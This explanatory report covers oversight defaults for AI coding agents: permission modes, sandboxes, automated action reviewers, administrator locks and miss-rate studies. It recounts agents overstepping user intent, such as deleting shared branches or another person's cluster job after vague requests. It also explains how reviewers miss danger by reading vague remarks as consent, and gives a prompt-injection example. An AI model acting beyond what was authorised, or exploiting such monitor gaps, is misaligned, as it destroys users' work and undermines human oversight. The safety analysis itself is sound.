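# Default oversight settings for AI agents on consumer and enterprise plans

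## What an oversight default is and who can change it

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it edit files, run commands, browse websites, send messages and buy things. Agent products usually let people decide how much of this an agent can do without a person's approval. The oversight default is what the agent is permitted to do, and which actions need approval, when nobody has changed a setting.

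### One request under four arrangements

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, describes an incident from its own log in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A user told a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a project kept under git, the standard version-control system. Some branches exist on the programmer's own machine and some on a server that the whole team uses. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local copies.

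The simplest safeguard is an approval prompt, a request that a person allow or refuse one proposed action before it runs. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent can read without asking but needs approval for the delete. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* shows a prompt that displays the command and offers "yes," "yes, and don't ask again for this kind of command," or "no." The prompt prevents the mistake only if the programmer reads the pattern and notices that it points at the server. Approval fatigue, the decline in attention from answering many prompts, makes this less likely. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of approval prompts.

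A sandbox, by contrast, is a technical boundary on the files, networks and programs an agent can reach, whatever it decides to do. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally runs inside one. Under the defaults in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands have no network access and can write only inside the current project, where the folder that holds git's own records is read-only. So the agent cannot delete anything on the team's server, and it cannot delete local branches because that means writing to git's records. Codex has to ask before crossing the boundary, whether it reads the request in the harmless way or the harmful one. The sandbox is dependable because its limits don't depend on what the user meant. For the same reason, once somebody opens the network and the git folder, it would allow the agent to delete either a stale branch or a colleague's unfinished work.

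An automated reviewer is a model that judges an agent's proposed action in place of a person. Anthropic calls its version auto mode, and OpenAI calls its version Auto-review. OpenAI also labels it "Approve for me" in a menu. Anthropic's reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's commentary so that the agent cannot use it to persuade the reviewer. Anthropic lists the branch deletion among the actions its reviewer should block, because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible. The agent then receives the refusal with a reason and looks for a safer approach. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person.

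The key measure is the miss rate, the share of dangerous actions that a human or automated reviewer lets through. The reviewer Anthropic described at launch missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude went beyond its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated a vague remark as consent. For instance, it took "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) as permission to overwrite a branch's history. A request to clean up old branches is similarly vague. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, objected in March 2026 that protections built on a model are inherently non-deterministic, and asked for a robust sandbox by default instead.

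In bypass mode, the agent acts with almost no approval or review, so it deletes the branches immediately. Claude Code's version still stops for a few actions, such as a command to erase the user's home directory, but not for deleting branches on a server. Anthropic tells people to use the mode only in isolated environments, such as containers or virtual machines without internet access. The lack of internet access matters here because a container with a working login to the team's server would not stop the agent from deleting the branches.

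An attacker could also cause the same deletion through prompt injection, which hides instructions in content the agent reads to divert it from its user's task. For example, a text file in a downloaded project might contain an instruction to delete the server's branches. Bypass mode offers no protection against prompt injection, whereas a person or a reviewing model might catch it, and a sandbox limits the damage.

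Products mix these arrangements. A permission mode is a named setting that determines which kinds of action an agent may take without asking. A sandbox can be used with any mode, so the oversight default is a combination of settings. Claude Code now starts most interactive sessions in auto mode. Codex starts with a sandbox and asks the user for permission to act outside it. Vibe Code, the coding agent of the French company Mistral, starts in a mode that allows file edits but asks before running shell commands, according to Mistral's *Safety, approvals, and permissions*. If the programmer typed the same four words into all three, a model would judge the delete in Claude Code, the sandbox boundary would stop it in Codex, and Vibe Code would ask the programmer.

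### Available, enabled, starting, locked

Vendors sell agents by plan tier, such as individual, small-team or enterprise. When people say that a plan "has" auto mode, they may mean that the plan includes the feature, that an administrator must switch it on before anyone can use it, that new sessions start in it without anyone choosing it, or that an administrator has locked the setting so users cannot change it.

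The default for auto mode in Claude Code has changed over time and differs by plan. Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview on the Team plan (*Auto mode for Claude Code*), and it was off in the desktop app until the organisation turned it on. From 14 August, Anthropic made it the starting setting on the individual and Team plans, while Enterprise users could choose it but did not start in it (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

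| Auto mode in Claude Code | In the plan? | Must an administrator switch it on? | Do new sessions start in it? | Locked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team, desktop app, March 2026 | Yes, as a preview | Yes | No | No, once switched on |
| Pro (individual), late August 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Team, late August 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Enterprise, late August 2026 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Enterprise, late August 2026, after an administrator disables auto mode | Yes | No | No | Yes, off |

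In late August, the oversight settings on the Team and Enterprise plans differed only in the starting mode. Team sessions started in auto mode and Enterprise sessions did not, but developers on either plan could switch with a keystroke or two. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default for interactive sessions on every plan, except in organisations that use its configuration for HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health records. Their sessions start in Manual mode, but anyone can still select auto mode.

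### Which layer wins

The vendor's built-in value applies only when nobody else has set one. For Claude Code, Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence* ranks five further places where a value can come from, and the higher one normally wins:

1. managed settings, which the organisation deploys
2. settings given on the command line for a single session
3. a personal file for one project
4. a shared file that travels with the project's code
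5. a personal file for all of the user's projects

The organisation's settings override all others. Among the rest, the setting with the narrower scope takes precedence. The team's file for a project overrides a developer's general preference, the developer's own exception for that project overrides the team's file, and a setting the developer types in at the time overrides that exception.

There are two exceptions to this rule for safety settings. First, a project file cannot start a Claude Code session in auto or bypass mode. This matters because people download projects from strangers, and before version 2.1.257 a project file could turn on bypass mode. Mistral handles the same risk by ignoring a project's configuration until the user marks the folder as trusted. Second, for a few restrictive settings, Claude Code applies the stricter value even when it comes from a lower layer. If a developer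 blocks the agent from reading files outside the project, the block stays in place even if the organisation's file would lift it.

An organisation's administrator can use the top layer to set defaults or to impose limits, a distinction that OpenAI's *Managed configuration* draws most clearly. A managed default is a starting value that users may change. Codex applies it at every launch, so a user's change lasts only for that session. An administrator lock, which OpenAI calls a requirement, is a limit that users cannot override. If a user's setting conflicts with a requirement, Codex falls back to a permitted value and notifies the user. OpenAI uses both in its own installation. The extracts in *Running Codex safely* show automatic review set as an ordinary configuration value and a requirement that confines Codex to its sandbox.

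Claude Code has the same distinction, but it is easier to get wrong because both kinds of setting are in one managed file. The starting mode an administrator sets there applies only when a terminal session begins, and according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, people can still switch to auto mode afterwards. To remove auto mode or bypass mode, the administrator has to set a separate key for each. The sample policy in Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* turns off bypass mode and makes Claude Code ignore users' own permission rules.

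An administrator's locks can also fail to apply. Codex fetches centrally stored requirements on what OpenAI calls a best-effort basis, so it runs without them if the download fails and it has no valid saved copy. A policy file on an employee's laptop does not reach a Claude Code session that runs on Anthropic's servers. Cowork, an agent in Anthropic's desktop app that runs on Claude Code, never fetches the policy that an administrator enters in Anthropic's web console. If an organisation delivers policy by more than one route, Claude Code by default uses the highest-ranked source and ignores nearly everything in the others without warning. An administrator should therefore check that a mode is locked everywhere employees run the agent.

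### What comes with a bigger plan

On an individual plan, one person is the user, the customer and the administrator, and sets any locks themselves. Team plans typically add an administrator with a console. Enterprise plans add a negotiated contract, and their customers are more likely to have auditors, regulators or clients who want to know what an agent did. OpenAI serves centrally stored requirements only to people signed in on a Business or Enterprise plan, although a file in a system directory can impose the same limits on a single machine.

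OpenAI lets teams export a record of each approval decision, including whether it came from the user or from configuration, but the export is off by default. Notice of changes also depends on the plan. When Anthropic changed the starting mode in August 2026, it delayed the change for Enterprise to give administrators time to review it. Individual users, who have no administrator, got a notice in the product. These arrangements let someone other than an Enterprise developer choose the setting beforehand and examine the record later, but they don't make the developer better at spotting a bad delete command.

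### Why the starting value matters

Defaults matter because many people never change them, and the classic evidence comes from retirement saving. Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American company that began automatically enrolling new employees in its 401(k), a savings plan funded by deductions from pay, on 1 April 1998. The company put 3% of their pay into a money market fund unless they declined. People hired in the twelve months before that date became eligible on the same day but had to sign up. Both groups could change their contribution or investments at any time.

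Automatic enrolment more than doubled participation among new hires, according to Chicago Booth's *Savings in America*. Many of them then kept contributing 3% to the money market fund, which very few earlier employees had chosen to do. Madrian and Shea attributed this partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the default as advice from the company. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2001) found in *For Better or for Worse* that half of automatically enrolled participants were still at the default rate and in the default fund after three years, and that, on average, the low rate and cautious fund roughly cancelled the gain from higher participation.

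*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. Each compared an opt-out choice, where the option applies unless the person declines, with an opt-in choice, where it applies only if the person asks. The opt-out version raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), or about 27 percentage points where the choice was a plain yes or no. The results varied widely, with 46 positive, ten showing no significant effect and two going the other way. Statistical checks suggested that, if anything, larger effects were missing from the literature, though Jachimowicz and colleagues advise caution about those checks because of this variation. According to *The Limits of Defaults* (2021), the features the meta-analysis examined reduced the variation by only 6.7%, and defaults have failed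 in vaccination, organ donation and personal finance. The 27-point average is therefore a poor forecast for any particular software setting.

Jachimowicz and colleagues found stronger effects when people read the default as a recommendation or as the existing state of affairs. Both conditions plausibly hold for an agent's permission mode, since a new user has reason to assume that the vendor considers its own starting mode safe. Effort is another commonly proposed cause, but the comparison with pensions is weaker here. Staying at a 3% pension contribution takes no daily effort, whereas a programmer whose agent asks about every command is interrupted every few minutes and can leave that mode with one key combination. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode, while the built-in default was still Manual. Permissive defaults don't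 push users to leave by interrupting them, so the research on defaults probably applies better to permissive settings than to strict ones.

The savings studies also followed a default that applied to newcomers and did not change afterward. A software vendor can change the default for existing customers, as Anthropic did for everyone on the affected plans who had never picked a mode. The pooled studies measured what people chose, not how much damage followed, and the potential damage differs much between the two settings. An employee who has been saving too little can raise the rate next month, but one approved command may delete work that nobody can recover.

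## Claude Code: how the starting permission mode changed, plan by plan

At the start of March 2026, Claude Code asked users on every plan for permission before each file edit and shell command. By the end of September, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode. Anthropic moved individual and small-team customers first and Enterprise customers last.

### The six permission modes

A Claude Code session is always in one of six permission modes. Anthropic describes them in its current documentation roughly as follows:

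| Mode | Runs without asking | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | File reads inside the project and a few other harmless actions | The user approves or refuses |
| Accept edits | The same, plus file edits and common file commands such as move and copy | The user approves or refuses |
| Plan | Reads, plus commands the automated reviewer approves | Edits wait until the user approves a written plan |
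| Auto | Reads and file edits inside the project | The automated reviewer allows or blocks |
| Don't ask | Reads inside the project and tools on a list approved in advance | Claude Code refuses |
| Bypass | Almost everything | A few actions still bring up a prompt |

In *Claude Code Modes Compared*, the cloud engineer Aleinikov (2026) sorts Claude Code's permission modes by who or what approves each action: the user, a reviewing model, a list the user wrote in advance, or nobody.

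Manual mode has different names on screen and in settings files, which can confuse developers. Anthropic (2026) relabelled it "Manual" on screen in July 2026, according to the Claude Code changelog, but its value in settings files is still `default` because sessions used to start in that mode. They no longer do, so a developer who wants to keep the approval prompts has to set the default mode to `default`.

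### From preview to default

The table shows when the starting permission mode changed for interactive sessions, where a person is at the keyboard. A dash means no change. The last column covers three cloud platforms that offer Claude models to their own customers.

| 2026 | Pro and Max (individual) | Team | Enterprise and Claude API | Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud, Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
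| Before 24 March | Start in Manual | Start in Manual | Start in Manual | Start in Manual |
| 24 March | – | Auto mode available as a preview | – | – |
| 1–5 June | – | – | – | Auto mode available to users who set a variable |
| 11 July | – | – | – | Auto mode available without the variable |
| 14 August | Start in auto | Start in auto | – | – |
| 25 September | – | – | – | Start in auto |
| 28 September | – | – | Start in auto | – |

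The preview of auto mode came out on 24 March, according to AI News Hub's *Claude Code Gets Auto Mode With AI-Based Permission Controls* (2026). Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* says an administrator had to approve it before anyone on a Team plan could use it, but Anthropic's own instructions required this only for the desktop app. In the terminal, developers could enable auto mode with a command-line option unless an administrator had blocked it.

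In the first week of June, Anthropic (2026) made auto mode available on the three cloud platforms for its Opus 4.7 and 4.8 models. Until 11 July, users there had to set an environment variable, a value the program reads when it starts, to use it.

On 7 August Anthropic announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode a week later. The new default required version 2.1.228 of Claude Code, or 2.1.233 on Windows, so people on older versions kept getting prompts.

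Auto mode stayed opt-in on Enterprise plans, the API and the cloud platforms. Anthropic's stated reason was "giving admins time to review the change." This doesn't imply that auto mode is riskier in a large company, and the same announcement argued that it was at least as safe as people approving prompts by hand. The reason also doesn't fully explain why Anthropic treated Team plans differently, because they have administrators too. Team administrators had seven days between the announcement and the switch, while Enterprise administrators had more than seven weeks, a promise of notice beforehand, and the option of making auto mode their organisation's default early.

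Anthropic had planned to move the remaining customers within a month of the announcement, but took about three weeks longer. It made the change on 25 September for the cloud platforms and for people who had turned off telemetry (the usage data Claude Code reports back). The entry for 28 September extends the change to "every plan and provider". According to the current documentation, version 2.1.283 was the first with the new rule.

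### Sessions that still start in Manual

The rule covers interactive sessions in a terminal or in the extension for VS Code, a code editor. It does not apply to organisations that use Anthropic's HIPAA configuration or have disabled auto mode.

The starting mode is less clear for non-interactive runs. A developer can run Claude Code from a script with the command `claude -p`, which takes one prompt and needs nobody present, or build it into other software with the Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for making agents. In the documentation from just before the late-September change, Anthropic listed both as starting in Manual. On 29 September, Anthropic moved `claude -p` runs and sessions built with the Python version of the SDK to auto mode if they use a third-party platform or have telemetry off. The entry doesn't mention the same runs on Anthropic's own service with telemetry on. A nightly script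 may therefore start in different modes depending on which company serves the model, so it is safer for its owner to set the mode explicitly. For automated test runs, Anthropic suggests the "don't ask" mode with an exact list of permitted commands.

Auto mode also needs a fairly recent model. If a session uses an older one, or if Anthropic has temporarily turned auto mode off on its servers, Claude Code starts the session in Manual. This fallback is cautious, but a developer who expected to leave a long task running will come back to an unanswered permission prompt.

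Claude Code's cloud sessions, which run on Anthropic's servers, have no Manual mode to start in. They allow file edits in every mode, so the strictest option for ordinary work is Accept edits. A developer who uses a phone or browser to control a session running on their own computer can't select auto or bypass mode from there. Anthropic began extending auto mode to most of its general Claude apps in late October.

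### How auto mode decides

Anthropic calls the automated reviewer a classifier. Many actions never reach it, because Claude Code works through a fixed order and stops at the first step that settles the matter. Combining Anthropic's documentation with its account of the design, the steps are:

1. **Rules that people have written.** A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule brings up an approval prompt, and an allow rule lets the action run. When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code sets aside any allow rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one that approves every Python command. It restores those rules when the session leaves auto mode.
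2. **Reads and edits inside the project.** These run without review, since the programmer can inspect and reverse edits through version control. The exceptions are writes to sensitive files, such as git's records and Claude Code's own configuration, which go to the reviewer. The first time the agent tries to read a file outside the project, Claude Code asks the user.
3. **The reviewer's first stage.** Everything else arrives here, including most shell commands, web requests and the starting of subagents (further agents that take on part of the task). The model gives a single yes or no, with instructions to err on the side of blocking.
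4. **The reviewer's second stage.** If the first stage flags an action, the model looks at the same material again and reasons through it before deciding.

Anthropic has since moved the boundary between the second and third steps. Since 23 September, read-only shell commands and commands inside a sandbox also wait for the reviewer when the review runs on Anthropic's servers.

Anthropic split the review into two stages to save time and money, because most actions pass the quick first check and need no reasoning. In its launch tests, the second stage cut wrongly blocked actions from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it also let through some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught.

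The reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's commands and the project's CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent. A line in that file such as "never force push" (never overwrite a branch's history on the server) therefore guides both the agent and the reviewer. Claude Code withholds the agent's commentary, the output of its commands, and the contents of the files and web pages it has read, so an attacker's text in a web page can't reach the reviewer directly. A separate check scans the command output, files and web pages before the agent receives them and attaches a warning if anything looks like prompt injection.

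Anthropic acknowledges that withholding output prevents the reviewer from distinguishing names the agent looked up from names it made up. Some of the later rules address this problem. If the agent tries to delete a folder whose name appeared only in the output of an earlier command, the reviewer blocks the deletion until the exact path is written out. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, Claude Code checks the state of the project and passes the result to the reviewer.

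### A worked example: "cancel my job"

In another case from Anthropic's incident log, a user told the agent to "cancel my job". The agent listed the jobs on a shared computing cluster, picked the one whose name looked closest and tried to delete it.

If nobody has written a rule about cluster jobs, the first step neither allows nor blocks the delete command, and the second doesn't apply because deleting a job isn't a file edit. The command then goes to the reviewer, which receives the words "cancel my job" and a command naming one particular job. It doesn't receive the list the agent chose from, so it can't check whether the agent chose the right job.

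Anthropic's built-in rules let the agent delete a job that it created earlier in the same session, but block it from deleting something it didn't create and the user didn't name. The job in the example falls under the second rule. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* lets a user's request override that block only if the message describes the exact action directly and specifically. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, but "clean up the repo" doesn't. "Cancel my job" doesn't authorise the deletion either, because it doesn't identify the job, and the one the agent picked might belong to a colleague. If the user replies with the job's exact name, the request covers the action and the reviewer can allow it.

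Users can also tighten the limits by message. If someone writes "don't push until I review", the reviewer blocks pushes that it would otherwise allow. The agent can't lift the restriction by deciding that the review has happened; the user has to say so. But the restriction exists only as a message in the conversation, and it may be lost when Claude Code summarises a long conversation to shorten it. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any restriction that has to hold.

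### What happens after a block

A blocked action doesn't end the session. At launch, Anthropic said the reviewer returned its reason with the refusal, but since version 2.1.208 most sessions return only the fixed phrase "Blocked by classifier". The user gets a notification and can approve and retry a blocked action from a list of recent refusals.

Claude Code pauses auto mode and shows the user a prompt after three refusals in a row or twenty in total. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. Any action that goes through resets the count of consecutive refusals. The total runs for the whole session and resets only when it reaches twenty and triggers a prompt. Nobody, including administrators, can change these limits.

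A scripted run has no user to step in. At launch, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached a limit. Anthropic later changed this so that the refused action doesn't run but the agent continues with the rest of the task. This suits a long overnight job, but the run may finish with a step missing, so the owner should check the refusals before relying on the result.

### The rules behind the name keep changing

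Between March and September, Anthropic changed what auto mode permits as well as who starts in it. The clearest example is pushing code, which means sending changes from the programmer's machine to the shared server. At launch, Anthropic gave pushing straight to the main branch as an example of what the reviewer should block, because it skips the review that teams usually require. Version 2.1.203 allowed routine pushes to that branch, and version 2.1.211 allowed pushes to any branch of the project the agent is working in, except those whose names mark them as release branches. The server's branch protection still applies, and the reviewer still checks for force-pushes and for secrets in the code.

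Both versions came out before the default changed in August. Most people who started in auto mode without choosing it therefore got a version that let an agent push to the main branch without asking anyone. In the spring, the reviewer would have stopped such a push.

Other rules became stricter. Since version 2.1.200 the reviewer has blocked the agent from disabling a test that guards a security feature. On 1 September Anthropic added a rule against reaching beyond the container or machine where the agent is meant to work. An administrator's April assessment of auto mode would have been out of date by August, because some rules had loosened and others had tightened. Claude Code has a command that prints the full list of current rules, and reading that list after an update is the only sure way to know what the default allows.

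### Users who had already chosen a mode

In August, people who had already set a starting mode in their personal settings file kept it, though Claude Code asked them once whether to switch to auto mode. Nothing changed for organisations where a Team administrator had set a default. On 29 September, Anthropic extended the one-time question to people on the cloud platforms and those with telemetry off.

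This treats developers who had not set a mode as having no preference. Those who liked Manual mode had no reason to write it into a settings file while it was already the default, so they were moved to auto mode along with people who had never thought about it. In the terminal, they saw a notice once, at the top of the first affected session. In VS Code, the notice stayed until they dismissed it. Pressing Shift+Tab once returns a terminal session to Manual, but the next session starts in auto mode again unless the developer edits the settings. The VS Code extension keeps the last choice between Manual, Accept edits and auto for later sessions.

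Claude Code also keeps offering auto mode to people who stay in Manual. Since version 2.1.247, the prompt for a shell command has included the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode". When the agent presents a plan, the first option is to approve it and continue in auto mode. A report on the user's recent sessions estimates how many prompts auto mode could have handled.

Enterprise developers also got these offers, unless an administrator had disabled auto mode. Developers could therefore accept the change from an ordinary prompt while their administrators were reviewing it.

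### Who pays for the reviewer

Each check sends part of the conversation and the proposed action to a reviewing model, which uses tokens, the units AI companies use to measure and bill for text. The reviewing model is normally Claude Sonnet 5, whichever model the user has picked for the work. At launch, Anthropic warned that auto mode might slightly raise token use and cost.

Anthropic stopped charging Pro, Max, Ultra and Team users for these checks on 7 August, the day it announced the new default. Enterprise, API and cloud-platform customers kept paying until 19 September, when Anthropic moved their checks to a version of the reviewer that runs on the provider's servers at no charge.

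Charges can still apply if Claude Code falls back to the older kind of check, which counts as ordinary usage on the customer's account. Claude Code warns when this happens, and in VS Code it asks whether to continue. Since 6 November, sessions that have telemetry off or reach Claude through a company's own gateway no longer fall back to it. If the server can't check an action, Claude Code asks the user or refuses. The three cloud platforms keep the earlier arrangement.

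The dates suggest that billing also contributed to the Enterprise delay, though Anthropic didn't give it as a reason. Starting every Enterprise session in auto mode while charging for each check would have added to customers' bills without their asking. In August Anthropic announced a single plan to end the charges and change the default for these customers, and the new default arrived nine days after the charges ended.

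### What an administrator can set

Administrators choose the starting mode with the managed setting `defaultMode`. Garner Health, a company of 550 employees, used it to make auto mode the default for everyone. Administrators can also remove auto mode by setting a separate key, `disableAutoMode`, to "disable". The option then disappears from the menu, and any session set to start in auto mode starts in Manual instead. Since version 2.1.251, `disableAutoMode` also applies to running sessions as soon as they receive it.

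An organisation that keeps auto mode needs to configure it. By default, the reviewer trusts only the current project and the servers already linked to it. It treats the company's other code repositories and cloud storage as outside destinations, and blocks the agent from sending data there. According to Anthropic, administrators fix this by describing the organisation's systems in ordinary sentences, much as they would for a new engineer. On Pro, Max and Team plans, Claude Code can draft the description from the project and recent sessions, but Enterprise administrators have to write their own.

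Administrators can add rules for the reviewer in the same way. A hard rule blocks an action whatever the user says, and Anthropic's built-in hard rule blocks sending private data out of the organisation. A soft rule blocks an action unless the user has specifically asked for it or a written exception covers it. Developers can add exceptions but can't delete the organisation's entries. Because those exceptions can override soft rules, Anthropic advises organisations to put anything that must never happen in a deny rule, which Claude Code applies before consulting the reviewer.

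An ask rule is the right tool for actions that should wait for a person. Two lines in the settings file make Claude Code ask before every push and pull request, and auto mode handles the rest. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Auto mode doesn't require that review by default, so an administrator who wants it has to write the rule.

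## The evidence Anthropic gave for replacing approval prompts

When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, it recommended it mainly to people who would otherwise work in bypass mode. Anthropic wrote that the switch was "arguably a regression" for someone who approved every action carefully. In August it made auto mode the default for people in Manual mode too, so it now had to show that the automated reviewer did better than their own approvals. Anthropic's standard was that auto mode be at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts".

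### What users do with approval prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of approval prompts, according to the August announcement. In March, Anthropic had put the rate at 93%. When Claude presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. Anthropic infers that many people approve single commands by reflex and check plans more closely.

The approval rate alone can't show that users approve commands carelessly, because it depends mostly on how many of the proposed commands are safe. Suppose an agent asks for approval 10,000 times and ten of the requests are dangerous. A perfect reviewer, who refuses only those ten, approves 99.9%. A user who approves all ten but refuses 300 harmless commands, because they are slow or irrelevant, approves 97%. In Anthropic's March tests, the automated reviewer allowed 99.6% of ordinary actions, and that high rate isn't evidence of carelessness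 either.

Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for routine commands. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), which examines how people review code written by agents, likewise treats earned trust, workload and habit as competing explanations for rising approval. The 39% figure shows that users don't approve everything, but people have more reason to reject a plan than a command to run the tests, because a plan contains many choices and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for changes.

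An approval rate doesn't measure all supervision, because people can also monitor an agent and interrupt it without refusing any request. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that experienced users auto-approve about twice as often as new users but also interrupt the agent more. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber cites figures from an earlier Anthropic study, in which full auto-approval rises from about 20% of the time among new users to over 40% by 750 sessions, while interruptions rise from about 5% of turns to 9%. Resilient Cyber interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the agent's work as a whole. But monitoring works better against an agent that slowly drifts from its task than against a delete command that finishes before anyone can react.

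Users' settings are stronger evidence that prompts were failing. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic says 5% allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed any script in a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a script can delete files or send data. Anthropic doesn't say whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those with rules. About 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, which is consistent with the quarter of interactive sessions that started in bypass mode.

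These people had removed some or all of the prompts, so how carefully they read the rest matters less. Auto mode suspends broad rules, so the new default helps people who had written such rules but never chosen a mode. It does less for people who had set bypass mode as their default, because they kept that setting, but it may keep others from switching to bypass mode. Gusto, a software company, adopted auto mode because repeated prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypass mode.

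### The study of 1,053 testers

To compare the reviewer with people who still had approval prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran.

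The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two caught, and the remaining cells follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

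The miss rate was therefore 86% for the testers and 11% for auto mode. Chance can't explain a split of 800 to 6.

The table also allows a rough estimate of how much a person could add to the reviewer. If the two made unrelated mistakes, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. They refused six, which suggests that the commands the reviewer missed were also harder for people to catch. Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only six more than auto mode stopped alone. A person who saw only the few actions that a reviewer had already passed might pay more attention than these testers did, but the study didn't test this.

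The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This decline is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue in the announcement. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous prompt. If the timing wasn't random, some of the decline could reflect differences between the testers who reached 50 prompts and those who didn't.

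Even early in a session, the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue within the session can't be the main reason they missed so many. They may have been used to clicking "yes" from earlier work, failed to understand the commands, or seen little reason to care about a test environment. The right remedy depends on the cause. Anthropic's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, according to its article on containment, and a similar cut would keep most people well below 50 prompts. But if the early rate holds, they would still catch only about one dangerous command in six.

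Anthropic's account of the study doesn't include how many safe commands the testers refused or auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions. These figures matter because a reviewer that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones but be useless. The evidence that auto mode rarely blocks safe work comes from the March tests, which used different data and an earlier version. Gusto found an auto mode refusal in roughly 10% of its session transcripts after mid-May, but that figure doesn't separate correct refusals from mistaken ones.

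### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, because an experiment with planted commands can't measure how much damage agents do in ordinary work. The sessions came only from accounts that had opted in to the use of their data for training and analysis.

A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured how severe the harm was, with 0 for overwriting a scratch file, 7 for deleting rows from a production database (one that a live service depends on), and 10 for leaking a company's entire source code. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action, so that Anthropic could separate an agent's overreach from harm the user had requested.

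At severity 7 or above, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These are percentages of flagged sessions, so they don't give the risk of an ordinary session. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto sessions. Serious harm would then have occurred in 63 of the manual sessions and 72 of the auto ones, making auto mode slightly worse overall. The announcement doesn't give the real flagging rates.

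The rates might differ because of how the safety systems flag sessions. If they flag a session because the agent attempted something dangerous, they will also flag auto mode sessions in which the reviewer blocked the attempt. Those harmless sessions would lower auto mode's percentage. Session length, however, could make a lower rate of harm per session more impressive. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about three companies that use auto mode, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. If auto mode sessions therefore contain more actions, each session has more chances to go wrong.

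Users also chose their own mode, because auto mode was still optional in May and June. Vorwerck interviewed Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto who uses auto mode for much of his work. When a session touches production infrastructure, he switches to Accept edits and checks each tool call by hand. If many people do the same, manual sessions will include more of the work that could cause production-level damage. Some of the gap between 6.3% and 2.4% may therefore come from differences in the tasks rather than in the quality of the approvals. This is less likely to explain the whole result, because there was also a gap at lower severities, and almost any session can cause minor damage such as losing a scratch file.

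The grading may favour auto mode as well. If the grading model shared the reviewer's tendency to treat vague remarks as consent, it would mark some harmful actions as requested and leave them out of the count. This would lower both percentages, but probably auto mode's more, because harmful actions often get past the reviewer for the same reason. Anthropic doesn't report how the model's grades compare with human ones.

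Anthropic could reduce the problem of self-selection by using the staggered change of default. For about six weeks, Team users who had never chosen a mode started in auto mode while similar Enterprise users still started in Manual. Anthropic could compare how the rate of harmful actions changed in the two groups across all sessions, not only flagged ones. Without such a comparison, the May and June figures give some support to auto mode but don't show how much harm it prevents.

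### Why the March and August figures are not a trend

The March tests measured the reviewer without any people for comparison. Here they are beside the result from the tester study:

| Test | What the reviewer judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March, ordinary work | 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | Blocked 0.4% |
| March, real overreach | 52 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | Missed 17% |
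| March, data leaks | 1,000 generated attempts to send data out | Missed 5.7% |
| August, tester study | 1,053 planted commands | Missed 11% |

The reviewer caught 83% of dangerous actions in March and 89% in August, but this doesn't show that it improved, because the two tests used different kinds of danger. The March test used 52 actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions and that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. Anthropic describes this kind of overreach as hard to catch because it looks like reasonable problem-solving taken too far. The August commands were clearly dangerous, and the vendor inserted them into work that hadn't led to them, which probably made them easier to recognise.

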